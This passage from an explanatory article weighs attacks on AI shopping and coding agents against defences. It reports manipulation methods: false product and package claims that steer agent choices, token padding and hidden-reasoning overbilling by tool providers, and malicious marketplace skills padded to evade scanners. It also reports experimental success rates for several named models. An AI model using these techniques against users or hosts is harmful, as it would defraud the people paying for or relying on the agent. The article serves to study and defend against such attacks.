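Online shopping offers a direct way to get paid. Louck and colleagues added a claim to a merchant's listing that the cheaper of two products was no longer available and that the dearer one had replaced it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recommended the dearer product in 73.3% of 90 tests. The resulting order was entirely consistent, with a real product at its displayed price. They also tested how well several checks caught different kinds of successful manipulation:

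| Effect of the merchant's text | Check | Orders rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The payment goes to the attacker's account | List of permitted payees | 634 of 634 |
| The price is higher than displayed | Ceiling at the displayed price | 534 of 534 |
| The agent picks the dearer product | Comparison of the order with the listing | 0 of 68 |

The first two checks work because the order contains something wrong. In the third case, the order is valid, and the false claim affects only the agent's choice.

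If the user has not stated a budget, A-VIP requires the agent to get confirmation before buying anything more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 steered choices. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests in which the more expensive product was right and the user had given no budget, but none of the 8 such requests with a budget.

Stating a budget therefore removes the unnecessary prompts, but the same rule would also allow a steered choice that fits the budget. A merchant can avoid the prompt by promoting a product that is already the cheapest.

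### Why authorization cannot judge a false claim

In a later paper, *Standing, Not Truth*, the same three researchers (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) examine the underlying problem. In their example, an agent has to install one of two software packages, `connreef` or `poolwarden`. `connreef` has a newer release and 69 times as many weekly downloads. The publisher of `poolwarden` falsely claims in its package description that development of `connreef` has stopped and that `poolwarden` is its maintained successor, and the agent installs `poolwarden`.

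No permission check has failed here. The publisher is allowed to edit its own description, the agent is allowed to read it, and the user asked the agent to install a package. The description contains no instruction that a filter could remove.

Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a publisher has standing, meaning that it is entitled to make a particular kind of claim about a particular subject:

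admissible(speaker, subject, kind of claim, value) ⇔ speaker = subject, or speaker ∈ authority(kind of claim)

Here "authority" is the set of parties the platform trusts for that kind of claim. The value, what the speaker asserts, appears on the left of the formula but not on the right, so the check can reject what `poolwarden`'s publisher claims about `connreef` without testing whether `connreef` is still active.

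For the same reason, the check accepts anything a publisher claims about its own product. If `poolwarden`'s publisher calls it the fastest package available, the publisher is allowed to make that claim whether or not it is true. Determining whether it is true takes evidence about the product, such as a speed test, which a list of permissions doesn't contain. Similarly, the capability tags in a tool's manifest describe what the tool can do, not whether its answers are right.

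The standing check works well within this limit. Removing the flagged sentence stopped 130 of 131 previously successful attacks and changed none of 348 ordinary choices. On 13 more models, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of 840 decisions, and 10.3% of those successes remained without the flagged sentence. Some of the remainder was not due to the false claim, since 6.6% of the successes remained even without any description.

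A digital signature made almost no difference. The attack succeeded in 69 of 72 cases when the attacker's package had a valid signature, compared with 72 of 72 without one. In half of the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although the signature proved only who had published the package.

Choosing a more resistant model is also difficult, because a model that resists one kind of false claim may not resist another. Claude Opus 5 followed the merchant's false claim in only 1.2% of the shopping tests but chose the attacker's package in 10 of 24 trials. GPT-5.5 followed the merchant's claim in 41.1% of the shopping tests but chose the attacker's package in none of its 24 trials. The package samples are small.

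The invoice firm can apply the idea of standing to `supplier_lookup`. If the firm treats the tool's provider as an authority on suppliers' bank details, it will accept a false account number from the provider. It could instead accept suppliers' addresses from the provider, but bank details only from the suppliers themselves, through a channel it already trusts.

### Overcharging and leftover budgets

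A paid tool can overcharge for work the user requested. Many AI services bill by the token, a short piece of text, so a longer answer costs more. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways for a provider to lengthen answers secretly, such as adding a hidden instruction to the user's request. Each made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.88 percentage points.

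Chen and colleagues also developed a test that needs no access to the provider's system. The tester asks a question normally, then asks it again with a request for a longer answer. The second answer is much longer if the service is honest, but only slightly longer if the service already pads its answers, because it has less room to lengthen them. The average detection rate was 85.1%, with false alarms below 2%. The test flagged 7 of 15 commercial services, although this shows only that they behaved as a padding service would.

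*Token Inflation* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider can also bill for tokens it never produced while evading existing methods of auditing token counts. Ling and colleagues prove that if a model's reasoning is hidden, no price based only on the visible output can both be fair to honest buyers and protect the seller from requests designed to cause excessive reasoning. The attacker in their proof is the buyer, but a buyer who can't see the reasoning also has no direct way to check a bill for it.

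A spending cap limits overcharging but does not prevent it. As another invented example, suppose an honest call costs 0.4 cents and the wallet allows up to 5 cents. The provider could pad its answers tenfold, charge 4 cents and stay under the cap. If 500 active users made 100 calls each, the provider would earn an extra 50,000 × $0.036 = $1,800. A payee list does not help, because the provider has to be on it to receive its ordinary fee. The provider could also return incomplete answers so that the agent keeps calling until it has used up the session's budget.

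Tool replies can increase the bill for the model as well. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) explains that a reply often stays in the agent's context, so the owner pays for the model to process it again at every later step. If each step adds r tokens of replies, the total after n steps is:

r + 2r + … + nr = r × n(n + 1)/2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads all earlier replies each time, 20 steps use 210,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 if the model processed each reply once. A reply can match the tool's declared format and still lead the agent to make more calls. The model usually does not know how many tokens the session has used, so the host has to keep count and stop the task when it reaches its token limit.

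### The victim's loss and the attacker's gain

Unless the attacker also sells access to the model, those extra tokens cost the owner money and earn the attacker nothing. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) separates what the criminal receives (criminal revenue) from the victim's direct losses, which include time spent on repairs. It counts wider harm, such as reduced trust in online banking, as indirect losses, and spending on prevention as defence costs.

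An attacker can earn far less than others spend on defense. One botnet, a network of hijacked computers, sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. The researchers repeated the study seven years later and found much the same overall pattern, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*.

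With invented amounts, some events at the invoice firm might look like this:

| Event | Firm's direct loss | Attacker's gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant pays $2,000 to the attacker | $2,000 and the time spent trying to recover it | $2,000 |
| The assistant pays $2,000 to a genuine supplier by mistake | $2,000 until the supplier returns it | $0 |
| A false reply causes $40 of unnecessary model use | $40 | $0 |
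| A biased recommendation leads to an account with $200 in extra fees | $200 | $30 commission |

The profit model helps predict what a criminal will find worthwhile, but the firm should set its limits according to its own expected loss:

expected loss = u × s × ℓ(G)

Here ℓ(G) is the firm's loss from each success under grant G. It does not depend on the number of other victims or the attacker's costs. A verified payee list can reduce direct theft to zero, but the firm still needs a ceiling because the assistant can overpay a genuine supplier. The ceiling also helps against someone who wants to harm the firm and does not care about profit.

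### Comparing sources

Checking an answer against another source lowers s. Yang and colleagues tested how agents handle false tool results. Telling agents to verify results made them less likely to repeat errors from all three kinds of tool, and largely preserved their accuracy when the results were correct. Labels marking a source as unreliable helped somewhat with web searches.

A second source used to check a tool's result has to be independent of that tool. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) found that retrying helped when a tool gave a false result once, but when the tool kept giving false results, agents still adopted wrong answers after checking. An agent may count a second call to the same unreliable source as a check.

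Querying `supplier_lookup` twice for the account number would therefore achieve nothing. The assistant should compare the number with the one on the firm's last successful payment, or the bookkeeper should phone the supplier on a number already on file. A second online lookup service might have copied its data from the first, and it would also receive the supplier's name. Comparing sources can reduce the risk from false answers while increasing how much data the firm gives away.

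### Disclosing commissions

Disclosure could help with skills like `money-radar`, the financial adviser whose publisher earned referral commissions. If users know about the commission, some will look elsewhere, which lowers s. Disclosure also leaves honest publishers free to earn commissions.

Telling the model about a commission is probably not enough. *Standing, Not Truth* did not test commissions, but its package experiments did test labels that identified an interested party. When each description was labelled as its publisher's own statement, the attack still succeeded in all 72 cases. The model often repeated the label and still relied on the claim. Adding a warning that nobody had verified the descriptions reduced the successes to 51.

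The strongest label marked the false sentence itself and included an instruction not to base the choice on it. This reduced the successes to 3, but in one of those the model mistook the label for an official warning about the honest package. The host should therefore show a commission notice directly to the user, outside the model's answer. These experiments did not measure how many users would then choose differently.

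A host could go further and remove referral codes from links, which would reduce g to zero for referral commissions. Honest publishers would also lose income, and a publisher could still favour companies that pay it in some other way.

### Removing and revoking tools

Removing a tool from a marketplace stops N from growing, so the sooner it is removed, the less it can earn. In the invented commission example, suppose the tool gains 500 installations a week and reaches 10,000 after 20 weeks. If the marketplace removes it after four weeks, it has 2,000 installations and earns $3,000 instead of $15,000.

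Marketplaces removed all 157 malicious skills that *Do Not Mention This to the User* identified after they were reported, but removal can be slow. In March 2026 JFrog, a security company, disclosed one of the five skills in Unit 42's study, and ClawHub still offered it for download in mid-May. The skill's author had padded a file with 22 MB of data to exceed many scanners' size limits. Attackers can also return under new accounts. Two of the five skills reused ClawHavoc's fake-prerequisite method with new servers.

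Removal does not affect copies that people have already installed, so Koi advised `postmark-mcp` users to uninstall the package and change any passwords they had sent through it.

Revocation reduces u for copies that are already installed. A host could check a list of withdrawn tools before each task, disable any it finds and cancel their credentials. For a remote tool, it could also block the provider's address. Blocking the address would have stopped `money-radar` from downloading new offers, but the host would have to disable a skill that has fixed referral links in its instructions.

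Revocation can't recover money or data that the attacker already has, and it depends on somebody noticing the problem. People usually notice a diverted payment when the real supplier asks for its money, but a user may never notice a biased recommendation, because the account they received works and they have no obvious reason to complain.
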